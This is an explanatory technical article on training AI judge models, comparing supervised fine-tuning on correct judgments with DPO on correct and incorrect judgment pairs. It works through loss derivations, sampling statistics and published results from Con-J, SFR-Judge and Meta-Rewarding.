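# Training AI judges on pairs of correct and incorrect judgments, compared with training on correct judgments alone

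## What a judge model is and how the two training methods work

A generative judge, or "LLM-as-a-judge", is a language model that reads one or more answers to a question, writes its reasons and gives a decision. Such judges now grade much of the text that other language models write. Developers can prompt a general model to do this or train a model for the job. Training usually starts from example judgments. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of correct judgments. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a correct and an incorrect judgment of the same answers, and raises the probability of the correct one relative to the incorrect one. Incorrect judgments take little effort to collect, but published experiments have produced different results on how much they improve a judge.

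A judgment can include both a rationale and a choice. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a judge called Con-J and had it compare two answers to a school maths problem. Soldiers building a 2,000-metre line have averaged 350 metres a day for three days, and the problem asks what they must average over the remaining two. Answer 1 miscalculates 2,000 − 350 × 3 as 1,400 and halves it to get 700 metres. Answer 2 correctly gets 950 and halves it to get 475. In the "rationale" field, Con-J described answer 1 as "straightforward and accurate" and answer 2 as slightly simpler in expression, with a correct result. In the "better_answer" field, it chose answer 2.

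The judgment is the whole output, the rationale is the reasons, and the verdict is the decision. This judgment counts as correct because its verdict matches the label. But its rationale is bad, because it praises the answer that contains the arithmetic slip and never mentions the slip. Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade rationales, and it gave this one 2 out of 5 for correctness and 1 out of 3 for agreement with the verdict. Like most people who train judges, though, they sort judgments by verdict alone, so a judgment like this would go into the training data as a good example.

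### Uses and tasks

Researchers first used strong models as judges to evaluate chatbots, because paying people to compare them is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. Researchers now routinely use frontier models as judges. For example, *CodeHOI* (2026), a paper on generating scenes of hands handling objects, ranks competing models by Claude Opus 5.5's pairwise verdicts and checks the ranking with three other judges.

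Judges also supply the reward signal for training other models. In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used their largest judge, SFR-Judge-70B, to score a smaller model's answers on a five-point scale. They then trained the smaller model on pairs of answers, with the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as the preferred example and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected example. When a judge scores answers wrongly in this setting, the other model is trained on those errors.

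The most ambitious use of a judge is to oversee more powerful AI systems. Ye and colleagues argue that people will find it hard to assess the output of such systems, that a judge can supervise them, and that a written rationale lets a person catch the judge's own errors. The soldiers problem, from the same paper, casts doubt on the last claim, because someone who read only the rationale would have learnt nothing about the arithmetic. Ye and colleagues also cite a warning that using AI to supervise AI may fail without human involvement.

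*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reasons for training a judge instead of prompting a frontier model: fine-tuned judges perform better at smaller sizes and resist common biases. But a prompted frontier model can score higher on some tasks. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on three benchmarks of reasoning problems, where OpenAI's o1, with only a prompt, averaged 76.6% and the best trained judge with an overall score averaged 51.8%. Both judges are now old, but the comparison suggests that the appeal of a trained judge on such problems is that it is small and cheap to run.

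Judges perform three main tasks. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one, sometimes with a tie allowed. In single rating, it sees one answer and a rubric and gives a score, commonly from 1 to 5. In classification, it decides whether an answer meets a stated condition, such as whether a document supports a claim. Most of the research uses pairwise comparison. Single rating seems to require more reasoning, since the judge has no second answer to compare with the first. When Wang and colleagues told their 8-billion-parameter judge to skip the rationale, its pairwise accuracy fell only from 81.0% to 80.1%, while its correlation with reference ratings fell from 0.68 to 0.58.

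A scalar reward model also evaluates answers, but it outputs numbers instead of text. It is a language model with a small new output layer that gives each answer a single score, and it is trained to score the better answer above the worse one. A generative judge keeps the language model's ordinary output and writes its decision as text, so people can read the decision and developers can train the judge with standard methods for training on text.

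### Scoring the judge

For pairwise comparison and classification, the basic measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match a reference label. The label is sometimes a human preference, which reflects human disagreement, and sometimes a fact. Singh and colleagues, for example, pair a response that reaches the known answer to a question with one that does not, so one response in every pair is objectively better. For single ratings, researchers usually report the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and reference scores, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relation and 0 means none. Correlation ignores a constant offset, so a judge that gives every answer one point too many can still have a correlation of 1.

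The order of the answers sways pairwise judges, a well-known defect that accuracy does not show. In *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of speech recordings, one judge was on average 29.4 percentage points more accurate when the correct recording came second. Frontier models are less affected. The four judges in *CodeHOI* changed their preference on 11.7% to 20.0% of pairs when the order was reversed.

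The remedy is to run every pair twice, once in each order. Consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer both times. Consistent accuracy, which *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025) calls "pair accuracy", is the share on which it picks the right answer both times.

A judge's apparent quality can depend heavily on the measure used. Xu and colleagues tested CompassJudger-7B on JudgeBench, a set of 350 hard pairs of answers, showing it each pair in both orders. It chose the same answer both times on 68.9% of pairs and the correct answer both times on 49.1%, so it chose the wrong answer both times on 19.7% and changed its choice on 31.1%. When a judge changes its choice, it is right in exactly one of the two orders, so CompassJudger-7B's ordinary accuracy, averaged over both orders, is about 64.7%.

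The same judge therefore scores 49% or 65% on the same test. The lower figure is still better than guessing, since a judge that tossed a new coin for each order would get 25% on consistent accuracy. Consistency by itself is harder to interpret. *mimeo* (2026), a study that used several frontier models as judges, notes that consistency has no fixed chance level once ties are allowed, because that level then depends on how often the judge calls a tie.

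Research groups do not all report the same measure. Singh and colleagues and Xu and colleagues use consistent accuracy. Wang and colleagues ran most of their pairwise benchmarks in both orders and reported the better of the two runs, which is generous. Scores from different papers are therefore often not comparable, though it is reasonable to compare two training methods within one paper.

### The two losses

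Each method trains the model by reducing a number called a loss, and both losses are computed from the probabilities the model assigns to judgments. Let $x$ be the judge's full input (the instructions, the question and the answers), $y^+$ a correct judgment of $x$, and $y^-$ an incorrect one. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, produces judgment $y$ after reading $x$. This probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so it is tiny, and people work with its logarithm instead. The closer the logarithm is to zero, the more likely the judgment.

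The SFT loss for one example is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

Making this small means making the correct judgment likely. Some implementations also divide by length, so that long judgments do not dominate.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the other loss. They developed it for chatbots and similar models, with human preferences between two responses. For judges, the correct judgment takes the place of the preferred response:

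$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before DPO began. Each fraction measures how far training has moved the probability of one judgment from that starting point. The difference in square brackets is the margin, which measures how much more the trained model favours the correct judgment over the incorrect one than the reference model does. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developer chooses $\beta$, a positive number.

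The formula looks arbitrary until one sees where it comes from. The older method had two stages. Developers first fitted a scalar reward model $r$, on the assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) that people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known solution to that second problem and solved it backwards for the reward:

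$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ takes a great deal of computation, but it depends only on $x$, so it is the same for both judgments and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. This leaves the DPO loss, which requires neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning stage.

This origin also explains why a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. Wang and colleagues trained SFR-Judge-8B further on the narrow task of judging answers that are based on supplied documents, and tried $\beta$ values from 0.7 down to 0.01. The lowest value gave the best result on that task, 55.6%, but slightly reduced the model's general judging ability.

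Some invented numbers make the two losses concrete. Take one pair of judgments on the soldiers problem, with these log-probabilities:

| | Correct judgment | Incorrect judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −42 | −40 |
| Model in training | −40 | −43 |

The reference model was slightly more likely to write the incorrect judgment. The SFT loss uses only the −40 in the bottom row of the table, so it equals 40, down from 42 before training.

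For DPO, the correct judgment has gained 2 and the incorrect one has lost 3, so the margin is 2 − (−3) = 5. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the number inside $\sigma$ is 0.5, $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.622, and the loss is −log 0.622, or about 0.474. Before training, the margin was 0 and the loss was log 2, or about 0.693. The useful comparison between DPO and training on correct judgments alone is which changes in the model lower each method's loss, because the sizes of the two losses aren't comparable.

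Suppose instead that training had also raised the log-probability of the incorrect judgment, to −37. The SFT loss would still fall from 42 to 40, even though the model would be more likely to write the incorrect judgment than the correct one. The margin would drop to 2 − 3 = −1, and the DPO loss would be about 0.744, higher than at the start.

An SFT gradient step pushes the parameters in the direction that raises $\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$. A DPO step combines that push with one that lowers $\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$, and multiplies both by a weight. The weight is large while the model has the pair in the wrong order relative to the reference, and it shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make a language model degenerate.

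### What the rejected judgments might add

Until 2024, judges were usually trained with SFT. Auto-J and Prometheus 2, two early open judges, were trained on judgments GPT-4 had written. FLAMe, from 2024, was trained on a large collection of human annotations. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) still list SFT as the most widely used method in their survey of the field, *From Generation to Judgment*.

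In one common version of the recipe, developers sampled judgments from a stronger "teacher" model, kept those whose verdicts matched the label and threw the others away. From 2024, several groups, including Ye's and Wang's, instead used the mismatched judgments as the rejected half of a DPO pair. *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the Con-J work, presents these contrastive pairs as the core of the method. Developers of newer judges often use reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts directly and needs no stored judgments to imitate.

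The question is what the incorrect judgment, $y^-$, contributes to training. To test this, we can train one judge with SFT on $(x, y^+)$ and another with DPO on $(x, y^+, y^-)$, keeping the inputs and labels the same.

Training on pairs adds the text of the incorrect judgment, which may argue fluently for the wrong answer, and a loss term that makes such text less likely. It adds no new label, because in a pairwise task without ties, if B is better, A must be the wrong verdict.

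Singh and colleagues prompted GPT-4o several times on each input and kept only the inputs that had produced at least one correct and one incorrect judgment, so that SFT and DPO would train on the same inputs. This is a fair way to isolate the training method, but it puts SFT at a slight disadvantage compared with how people would use it in practice, because SFT doesn't need incorrect judgments and could also have used the inputs on which GPT-4o was always right.

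Even with matched inputs, the two runs differ in other ways. The DPO judge also trains against a reference model, with a chosen value of $\beta$ and a weight that varies by pair. Many DPO recipes for judges, including those of Ye and Wang, also add an SFT term on the correct judgment. If the DPO judge performs better, the rejected judgments are one possible cause among several.

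## How correct and incorrect judgments are paired

The easiest source of contrastive pairs is the model the developer is about to train. A language model samples each token at random, so the same prompt can produce different judgments. On a hard enough question, some will be right and others wrong, and the developer needs only a label giving the correct verdict to sort them.

### Con-J's procedure

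Ye and colleagues began with Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and a set of questions for which human annotators had marked the better of two answers. They shuffled the answers, so that position gave no clue to the label, and then took four steps for each question:

1. They ran the same prompt eight times with different random seeds, with a limit of 512 tokens per judgment.
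2. A program read the verdict in each judgment's "better_answer" field. Judgments that matched the label went into a positive set and all others into a negative set.
3. They paired positive judgments with negative ones, up to a maximum of four pairs.
4. They ran two more prompts that named the better answer, once truthfully and once falsely, and made the two outputs into a further pair.

The paper describes step 3 inconsistently. It calls the pairs the "direct product" of the positive and negative judgments, which would give 16 pairs from four of each, but it also says that a question can yield at most four pairs. Four is the right number if each judgment appears in only one pair, which is probably how the pairs were made.

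The negative set also includes judgments with no verdict, such as those that hit the 512-token limit. Ye and colleagues found this useful because the judge's outputs otherwise kept getting longer during training. But a pair of one finished and one unfinished judgment mostly trains the model to finish within the limit, rather than to judge which answer is better.

In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) developed nearly the same scheme at about the same time. They sampled judgments from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and paired correct ones with incorrect ones for DPO. They also tried rationales written with the correct answer provided, but only for a judge trained with SFT.

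### When every sample agrees

Sampling yields no pair when all eight judgments give the same verdict. Suppose the judge has the same probability $p$ of being right on every question, and that the samples are independent. The chance of eight matching verdicts is then

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

This is about 6% at 70% accuracy and about 66% at 95%. The table gives the results for other values, along with the average number of pairs per question if each judgment appears only once.

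| Accuracy | No pair from 8 samples | Average pairs from 8 samples | No pair from 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6% | 2.3 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 17% | 1.6 | 1% |
| 90% | 43% | 0.8 | 12% |
| 95% | 66% | 0.4 | 36% |

A more accurate judge therefore produces fewer pairs for its own DPO training. Drawing more samples per question helps, but at 95% accuracy, even 20 samples leave over a third of the questions without a pair.

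Hints avoid this difficulty by giving the model the verdict to justify. For the soldiers problem, the truthful prompt would state that answer 2 is better than answer 1 and ask for the rationale. The false prompt would state the reverse, and the model would have to argue for 700 metres. If the output isn't in the required format, Ye and colleagues ask for a rationale alone and insert it into a template that already contains the verdict. The hint isn't used in training, because the loss treats both judgments as responses to the ordinary prompt.

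Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced this kind of hint in *STaR*, a method for training a model on its own reasoning. They gave the model the correct answer only for problems it had failed, since a model that trains only on its successes learns nothing from the problems it can't yet solve. Con-J uses false hints as well as true ones. Its published algorithm also adds a hinted pair for every question, although Ye and colleagues present hints as a remedy for cases where all the sampled judgments agree.

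They tested the value of the hints by training a judge without them. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| | Creative writing | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Trained without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Trained with hints | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |

Hints account for 11.1 points of the 18.8-point gain on creative writing, 7.6 of the 21.6 on maths and 1.9 of the 8.4 on code.

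Ye and colleagues say the hints make every question usable, but at first sight this benefit seems too small to explain an 11-point gain. If the untrained model had a 53.6% chance of being right on every creative-writing question, its eight verdicts would all match on fewer than 1% of the questions, so the hints would recover less than 1% of the data.

But real questions differ in difficulty, and for any given average accuracy, the rate of unanimity is lowest when the judge is equally likely to be right on every question. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy is 70%, but about 34% of the questions would yield no pair, compared with 6% if it were right 70% of the time on every question.

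The size of the maths training set suggests that the untrained model gave the same verdict all eight times on most of the maths questions, unless Ye and colleagues left out much of their data. The final maths judge was trained on about 64,000 pairs, from a dataset of about 50,000 questions. If every question supplied a hinted pair, as the algorithm specifies, only about 14,000 pairs can have come from ordinary sampling. Sampling would have produced about 130,000 pairs if the model had had the same 63.4% chance of judging correctly on every question.

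On that reading, Ye and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Removing the hints would also have removed most of the training pairs, and they found elsewhere in the paper that accuracy rises with the number of pairs. The hinted judgments are also a different kind of text, since the model wrote them to defend a verdict it had been given. The paper doesn't include a judge trained without hints on an equal number of pairs, which would help separate these effects.

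### Pairs from a larger teacher

Wang and colleagues took their judgments from a teacher. They sampled 20 judgments per prompt from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, sorted them against the labels and used the results to train judges of 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters. The full set held 680,000 pairs of three types:

- **Rationale plus verdict (70%).** These are ordinary contrastive pairs.
- **Verdict only (15%).** Wang and colleagues deleted the rationales from pairs of the first type and changed the prompt to ask for the verdict alone.
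- **Reconstruction (15%).** The model sees the question and a correct judgment, and must write the answer or answers that the judgment was about. The preferred example is the original text. The rejected example is an attempt by a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Verdict-only pairs are useful because of how DPO computes the margin. The log-probability of a judgment is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If a judgment has 200 tokens and one of them states the verdict, that token supplies one of the 200 terms, and training can widen the margin by changing the probabilities of the other 199. In a verdict-only pair, the whole margin depends on the verdict.

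These pairs had a large effect for their number. Training without them lowered the 8-billion-parameter judge's average on pairwise benchmarks from 80.9% to 76.3%, even though the judge wrote out rationales in both tests. This suggests that pairs of long judgments are an inefficient way to teach a judge to reach the right verdict.

The reconstruction pairs contributed much less. Removing them lowered pairwise accuracy by 0.6 points, to 80.3%, and raised the correlation with reference ratings from 0.68 to 0.70. The rejected text in these pairs is a poor copy of an answer and contains no wrong verdict, so they aren't contrastive pairs in the usual sense.

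Wang and colleagues also tested whether it matters which model writes the incorrect judgments. They trained two 8-billion-parameter judges, both with correct judgments from the 70-billion-parameter teacher. The incorrect judgments came from the same teacher for one judge and from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the other.

| | Incorrect judgments from the 70B model | Incorrect judgments from the 8B model |
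|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 78.83% | 77.56% |
| Pairwise consistency | 85.94% | 80.70% |
| Correlation with reference ratings | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Classification accuracy | 85.48% | 84.54% |

Training on the weaker model's errors worsened results on every measure, especially consistency. Wang and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that DPO benefits from pairs that are hard to tell apart.

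The result is surprising because SFR-Judge-8B starts out as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the weaker model's errors should resemble those the untrained judge would make, and these might seem the most useful errors to train against. A likely explanation is that the two judgments in each pair came from different models, so the judge could widen the margin between them by favouring the larger model's style, whatever the verdict. Style helps much less when one model writes both judgments, as Qwen2-7B-Instruct does in Con-J.

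This was a single comparison from an early stage of the project, with one judge per condition, so the 1.3-point difference in accuracy could be partly chance. The 5-point difference in consistency is harder to explain that way.

The largest judge, SFR-Judge-70B, has the same model as teacher and student, so its rationale-plus-verdict and verdict-only pairs are self-generated. Training raised its pairwise accuracy from 80.8% to 84.3%, while the 8-billion-parameter judge rose from 71.3% to 80.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the lack of a stronger teacher. But the larger model also had less room to improve. Con-J's gain of 21.6 points on maths also shows that self-generated pairs can greatly improve a judge, at least when the test questions resemble the training questions.

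### Pairs without labels

Both of these methods need a label for every question. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid these labels by having a model choose between its own judgments. They first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on human-ranked responses, so the method did use human preferences at the start. The same model then wrote answers, scored them out of 5 and acted as a "meta-judge" by comparing its own judgments.

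For each prompt, the model wrote seven answers and judged each one 11 times. Wu and colleagues kept the answer whose scores varied most. The meta-judge then compared that answer's judgments two at a time, in both orders, and chose the one that followed the scoring rubric more accurately. This took up to 110 comparisons per answer. Wu and colleagues converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and paired the highest-rated judgment with the lowest-rated one for DPO.

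The rejected judgment is the one the model rated lowest, which does not establish that it is wrong. The model's preferences also soon drifted. The meta-judge favoured the judgment that gave the higher score 63.0% of the time before the first round of training and 97.7% of the time after it. The judge therefore learnt to give higher scores, and its average rose over two rounds from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, leaving little room to distinguish good answers from very good ones. The meta-judge also increasingly favoured whichever judgment came first.

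Wu and colleagues trained on judgment pairs in only the first two of their four rounds, and only on pairs of answers in the last two. The judge's agreement with human rankings started at 63.2%, fell to 57.7% after the first round, rose to 66.6% after the second and ended at 63.0%, about where it began. The test set had only 190 prompts, so some of these changes are noise. But the judge's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 61.7% to 64.5%.

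Human labels also contain errors, but they stay fixed while the model changes. When a judge picks its own training pairs, the labels can change with the model, and a small bias in one round can become a large one in the next.

### Lucky guesses and bad reasons

Comparing a judgment with a label checks only its verdict, not its reasoning. This kind of sorting rests on the assumption, stated by Zelikman and colleagues, that rationales that lead to correct answers are better than those that lead to incorrect ones. The assumption is reasonable when a correct answer is hard to reach by accident, but a pairwise judge that can't declare a tie has only two verdicts to choose from, so it will often be right by accident.

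A simple model shows how often this could happen. Suppose that a judge knows the better answer on a share $k$ of the questions, and always gives the right verdict there. On the rest it tosses a fair coin. Its accuracy is then

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

which gives $k = 2a - 1$. The untrained Con-J model had an accuracy of 63.4% on maths, so it would know the answer to 26.8% of the questions and guess on the other 73.2%. Half of the guesses, or 36.6% of all judgments, would be right by luck. Since 63.4% of all judgments are correct, lucky guesses would make up 36.6/63.4 of them, or about 58%.

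With five options instead of two, as in one of the question sets Zelikman and colleagues used, the same accuracy would imply that only about 14% of correct answers were lucky.

The 58% figure assumes that the labels are right, that the judge's guesses are equally likely to be right or wrong, and that the judge is never consistently wrong. The last assumption is the least realistic. A judge that misunderstands some type of problem will make the same mistake on every sample, so those errors aren't matched by lucky correct guesses. The 58% is therefore an upper limit for a judge whose guesses are even. The true share for Con-J's starting model was probably lower, because under these assumptions its samples would all agree on only about 27% of the maths questions, and the size of the training set suggests that they agreed on far more.

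The calculation implies a bigger problem for sampled pairs than for SFT data. A question the judge always gets right never produces an incorrect judgment to pair with a correct one. Under these assumptions, every sampled pair therefore comes from a question on which the judge was guessing, and every preferred judgment is a lucky guess, whereas SFT would also train on questions the judge knows. Real judges fall somewhere between knowing and guessing on many questions, but sampling should still tend to find pairs where the judge is least reliable, which is where a correct verdict is the weakest evidence that the reasoning is sound.

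Hinted judgments have a different weakness, because the prompt gives the model the verdict. A match with the label then shows only that the model followed the instruction.

Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o check the verdicts and rationales of the positive judgments in 12,000 of their maths pairs. It agreed with the verdict in 9,050 cases and gave the rationale full marks in 5,869 of those, so about half passed both tests. Some of the failures must be GPT-4o's mistakes, since it picks the better maths answer only 74.8% of the time. But human graders who discussed a sample of its ratings thought it tended to be too lenient towards bad rationales. Training on the pairs with the best-rated rationales produced a somewhat more accurate judge than training on the rest.

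The rejected judgment in a pair can have the opposite fault, a wrong verdict after partly sound reasons. The trained Con-J judge once compared two programs that were meant to reverse a list of planet names and put them in lower case. It correctly wrote that the second program "accurately meets the question's requirements", but it chose the first, which doesn't do the two steps together. Sorting by verdict would put this judgment in the negative set, and DPO would then lower the probability of the whole text, including the true part.

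The sorting is even cruder for single ratings. Wang and colleagues count a judgment as correct only if its score matches the label, so when the label is 5, a judgment that gives 4 is as eligible for rejection as one that gives 1. The rejected judgment in a pair can therefore be almost right, with reasons as good as those in the correct one.

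## Why imitating correct judgments may not teach a judge to tell answers apart

Ye and colleagues justify training on contrastive pairs by arguing that judgments with opposite meanings can share most of their words. Their example is the sentence "answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2", which would do as a short judgment of the soldiers problem. For another pair of answers, the correct judgment might be the same sentence with the two numbers swapped, which leaves nine of the eleven words unchanged.

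The argument has four steps:

1. Correct and incorrect judgments share most of their wording.
2. SFT raises the probability of everything in a correct judgment, including the shared wording.
3. In a contrastive pair, the shared wording appears on both sides, so its effects cancel.
4. Training on pairs therefore concentrates on the words that decide the verdict, while SFT may only teach a model to sound like a judge.

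Ye and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't state the cancellation explicitly. Their data does contain the shared wording, because every Con-J judgment uses the same two field names in the same order. They warn that adding too much SFT loss to the DPO loss can quickly inflate the probability of the correct judgments and harm the judge, which they attribute to the fixed template.

Wang and colleagues also argue that a long rationale dilutes the training signal for the few tokens that determine the verdict. In one of their examples, a judge compares two responses about technology at work, discusses how detailed each one is, and ends with the letter B. Most of the tokens in that judgment only make the text coherent.

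A short calculation shows how severe the dilution can be. The probability of a particular correct judgment is the probability of reaching the right verdict, multiplied by the probability of that exact wording given the right verdict. The SFT loss is therefore a sum of two parts:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) = -\log P(\text{right verdict}) - \log P(\text{this wording} \mid \text{right verdict})$$

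The first part of the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, for a judge split evenly between two verdicts. In the invented example from earlier, the loss on the correct judgment was 42 before training. If that judge were evenly split, learning the right verdict perfectly would lower the loss only to about 41.3. The remaining loss comes from the wording, so a developer who watched only the loss could hardly tell whether the judge had learnt to choose the right verdict.

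But dilution also affects DPO, which is why Wang and colleagues added verdict-only pairs. So dilution is a reason to include short training targets, but it doesn't by itself justify training on pairs instead of correct judgments alone.

### The two gradients

Steps 2 and 3 of the argument describe how a single training update changes the model, so we can check them by working out the gradients.

At each position in the text, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

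$$\pi_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If the training example has token $t$ at this position, its SFT loss is $-\log \pi_t = -z_t + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$. Differentiating with respect to the logit of any token $v$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{SFT}}}{\partial z_v} = \pi_v - \mathbf{1}[v = t]$$

where the last term is 1 for the target token and 0 for all others. Gradient descent moves against this slope. It therefore pushes the target's logit up with a strength of $1 - \pi_t$ and pushes every other logit down with a strength equal to that token's own probability. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, build their analysis of both methods on this result.

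Suppose the judge is about to write "1" or "2" and gives each a probability of 0.5. If the correct judgment has "2" here, SFT pushes "2" up by 0.5 and "1" down by 0.5. The wrong verdict loses probability even though it never appears in the training example.

The same formula gives a rough measure of dilution. Take a 200-token judgment with a loss of 42, where one token decides the verdict and has a probability of 0.5. If the remaining loss is spread evenly over the other 199 tokens, each has a probability of about 0.81 and receives an upward push of about 0.19. The pushes on the wording then total about 37, compared with 0.5 for the decision. The two may not compete, since they may change different parts of the model. Dilution does harm only when they do compete, for example when the optimiser limits the overall size of each step, or when the same parameters control both the wording and the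 decision.

For DPO, write $m$ for the margin, so that the loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$. Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\beta(1 - \sigma(\beta m))$. The reference model is frozen, so only the trained model's probabilities contribute to the gradient of $m$:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,(1 - \sigma(\beta m))\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\right]$$

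The subtraction in the square brackets cancels the gradients of the shared wording. The cancellation is exact up to the first token where the two judgments differ, because the same token in the same context has the same gradient. Suppose the rejected judgment of the soldiers problem is the eleven-word sentence with its numbers swapped. The gradients for the opening word "answer" cancel. The next word is "1" in the correct judgment and "2" in the incorrect one, so DPO pushes the probability of "1" up and the probability of "2" down.

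After that, the contexts differ, because "has logical errors" follows "answer 1" in one judgment and "answer 2" in the other. A model probably handles the phrase similarly in both contexts, so the gradients should be similar and mostly cancel, but this isn't guaranteed. Two judgments that a model samples independently will often diverge within a few words and then make different points in a different order, so the gradients in real pairs cancel only approximately.

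The example also suggests that the verdict tokens may not be the ones to train. Once the judge has written that answer 1 has logical errors, it is almost certain to name "2" as the better answer. The training signal on a token approaches zero as the token's probability approaches 1, so neither method trains the final "2" much. The judge had already made its decision at the second word. In a longer rationale, the deciding word could be anywhere, and a developer can't easily mark it for extra weight.

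### A toy judge

A judge with just two adjustable numbers shows how these pushes add up. With probability $\sigma(s)$, it writes a judgment in the expected template. Otherwise it writes something useless. Independently, it has a probability $\sigma(d)$ of favouring the right verdict. Since $1 - \sigma(d) = \sigma(-d)$, its two usable outputs have these probabilities:

$$\pi(\text{right}) = \sigma(s)\,\sigma(d) \qquad \pi(\text{wrong}) = \sigma(s)\,\sigma(-d)$$

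When $s = d = 0$, the judge writes the right judgment a quarter of the time, the wrong one a quarter of the time, and useless text the other half. If SFT raises $s$ to 2 and $d$ to 0.2, the judge uses the template 88% of the time, and 55% of its verdicts are right. The right judgment's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.48, but the wrong one's also rises, to 0.40.

The wrong judgment is now more than 1.5 times as likely as before training, even though the judge has become slightly more accurate. A rise in the probability of wrong judgments therefore doesn't prove that SFT has failed. It happens whenever the probability of the template rises by a larger factor than the probability of the wrong verdict falls.

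DPO treats the same two judgments differently. The difference between their log-probabilities is

$$\log \frac{\sigma(s)\,\sigma(d)}{\sigma(s)\,\sigma(-d)} = d$$

so $s$ cancels exactly, and the margin is just the change in $d$ since the start of training. This is the argument of Ye and colleagues in its purest form. It also has a drawback: a judge trained only on these pairs would keep writing useless text half the time. Con-J partly avoids this by counting an output without a verdict as an incorrect judgment, since a pair that contains such an output does train $s$.

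SFT does not necessarily neglect $d$. For one correct judgment, its push on $s$ is $1 - \sigma(s)$ and its push on $d$ is $1 - \sigma(d)$. Both equal 0.5 at the start, so on a single question the template and the verdict improve at the same rate, and the wrong judgment becomes less likely from the first step. Shared wording within a judgment can therefore produce the pattern that worries Ye and colleagues only if the template also receives more of the training than the verdict does.

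It will if every question uses the same template but needs its own verdict. Suppose there are 20 training questions, which share one $s$ but have a separate $d$ each, so that nothing the judge learns about one verdict helps with another. Then $s$ receives 20 pushes for every one that a given $d$ receives. If the steps are small, the two numbers after an amount of training $\tau$ satisfy

$$s + e^s - 1 = 20\tau \qquad d + e^d - 1 = \tau$$

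When $s$ reaches 2, each $d$ has reached 0.2. These are the values used above. The table shows the same judge as training continues, with 1 unit being the amount of training needed to reach that point.

| Training | $s$ | $d$ | Right judgment | Wrong judgment | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 55% |
| 7 | 4 | 1.04 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 74% |
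| 18 | 5 | 1.90 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 87% |

A developer who stopped after 1 unit of training would conclude that SFT had taught little besides the template. After 18 units, SFT reaches 87%, and the wrong judgment is rarer than it was before training.

But the 87% holds only for the training questions. A new question has its own $d$, still at 0, so the judge would have to guess. If one rule decided every question, all the questions would share a single $d$, and SFT would improve it as fast as the template. Real judges must fall between these two cases. They can reuse some of what they learn, such as how to check a subtraction, but the right verdict depends on the particular answers. The less the questions have in common beyond their template, the more SFT will favour the template.

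With $\beta$ = 0.1, DPO's push on $d$ is $0.1 \times (1 - \sigma(0.1d))$, which starts at 0.05, a tenth of SFT's. It exceeds SFT's only when $d$ passes about 3.1, when the judge already gives the right verdict on that question about 96% of the time. So in this model, training on pairs removes the push on the template without strengthening the push on the verdict.

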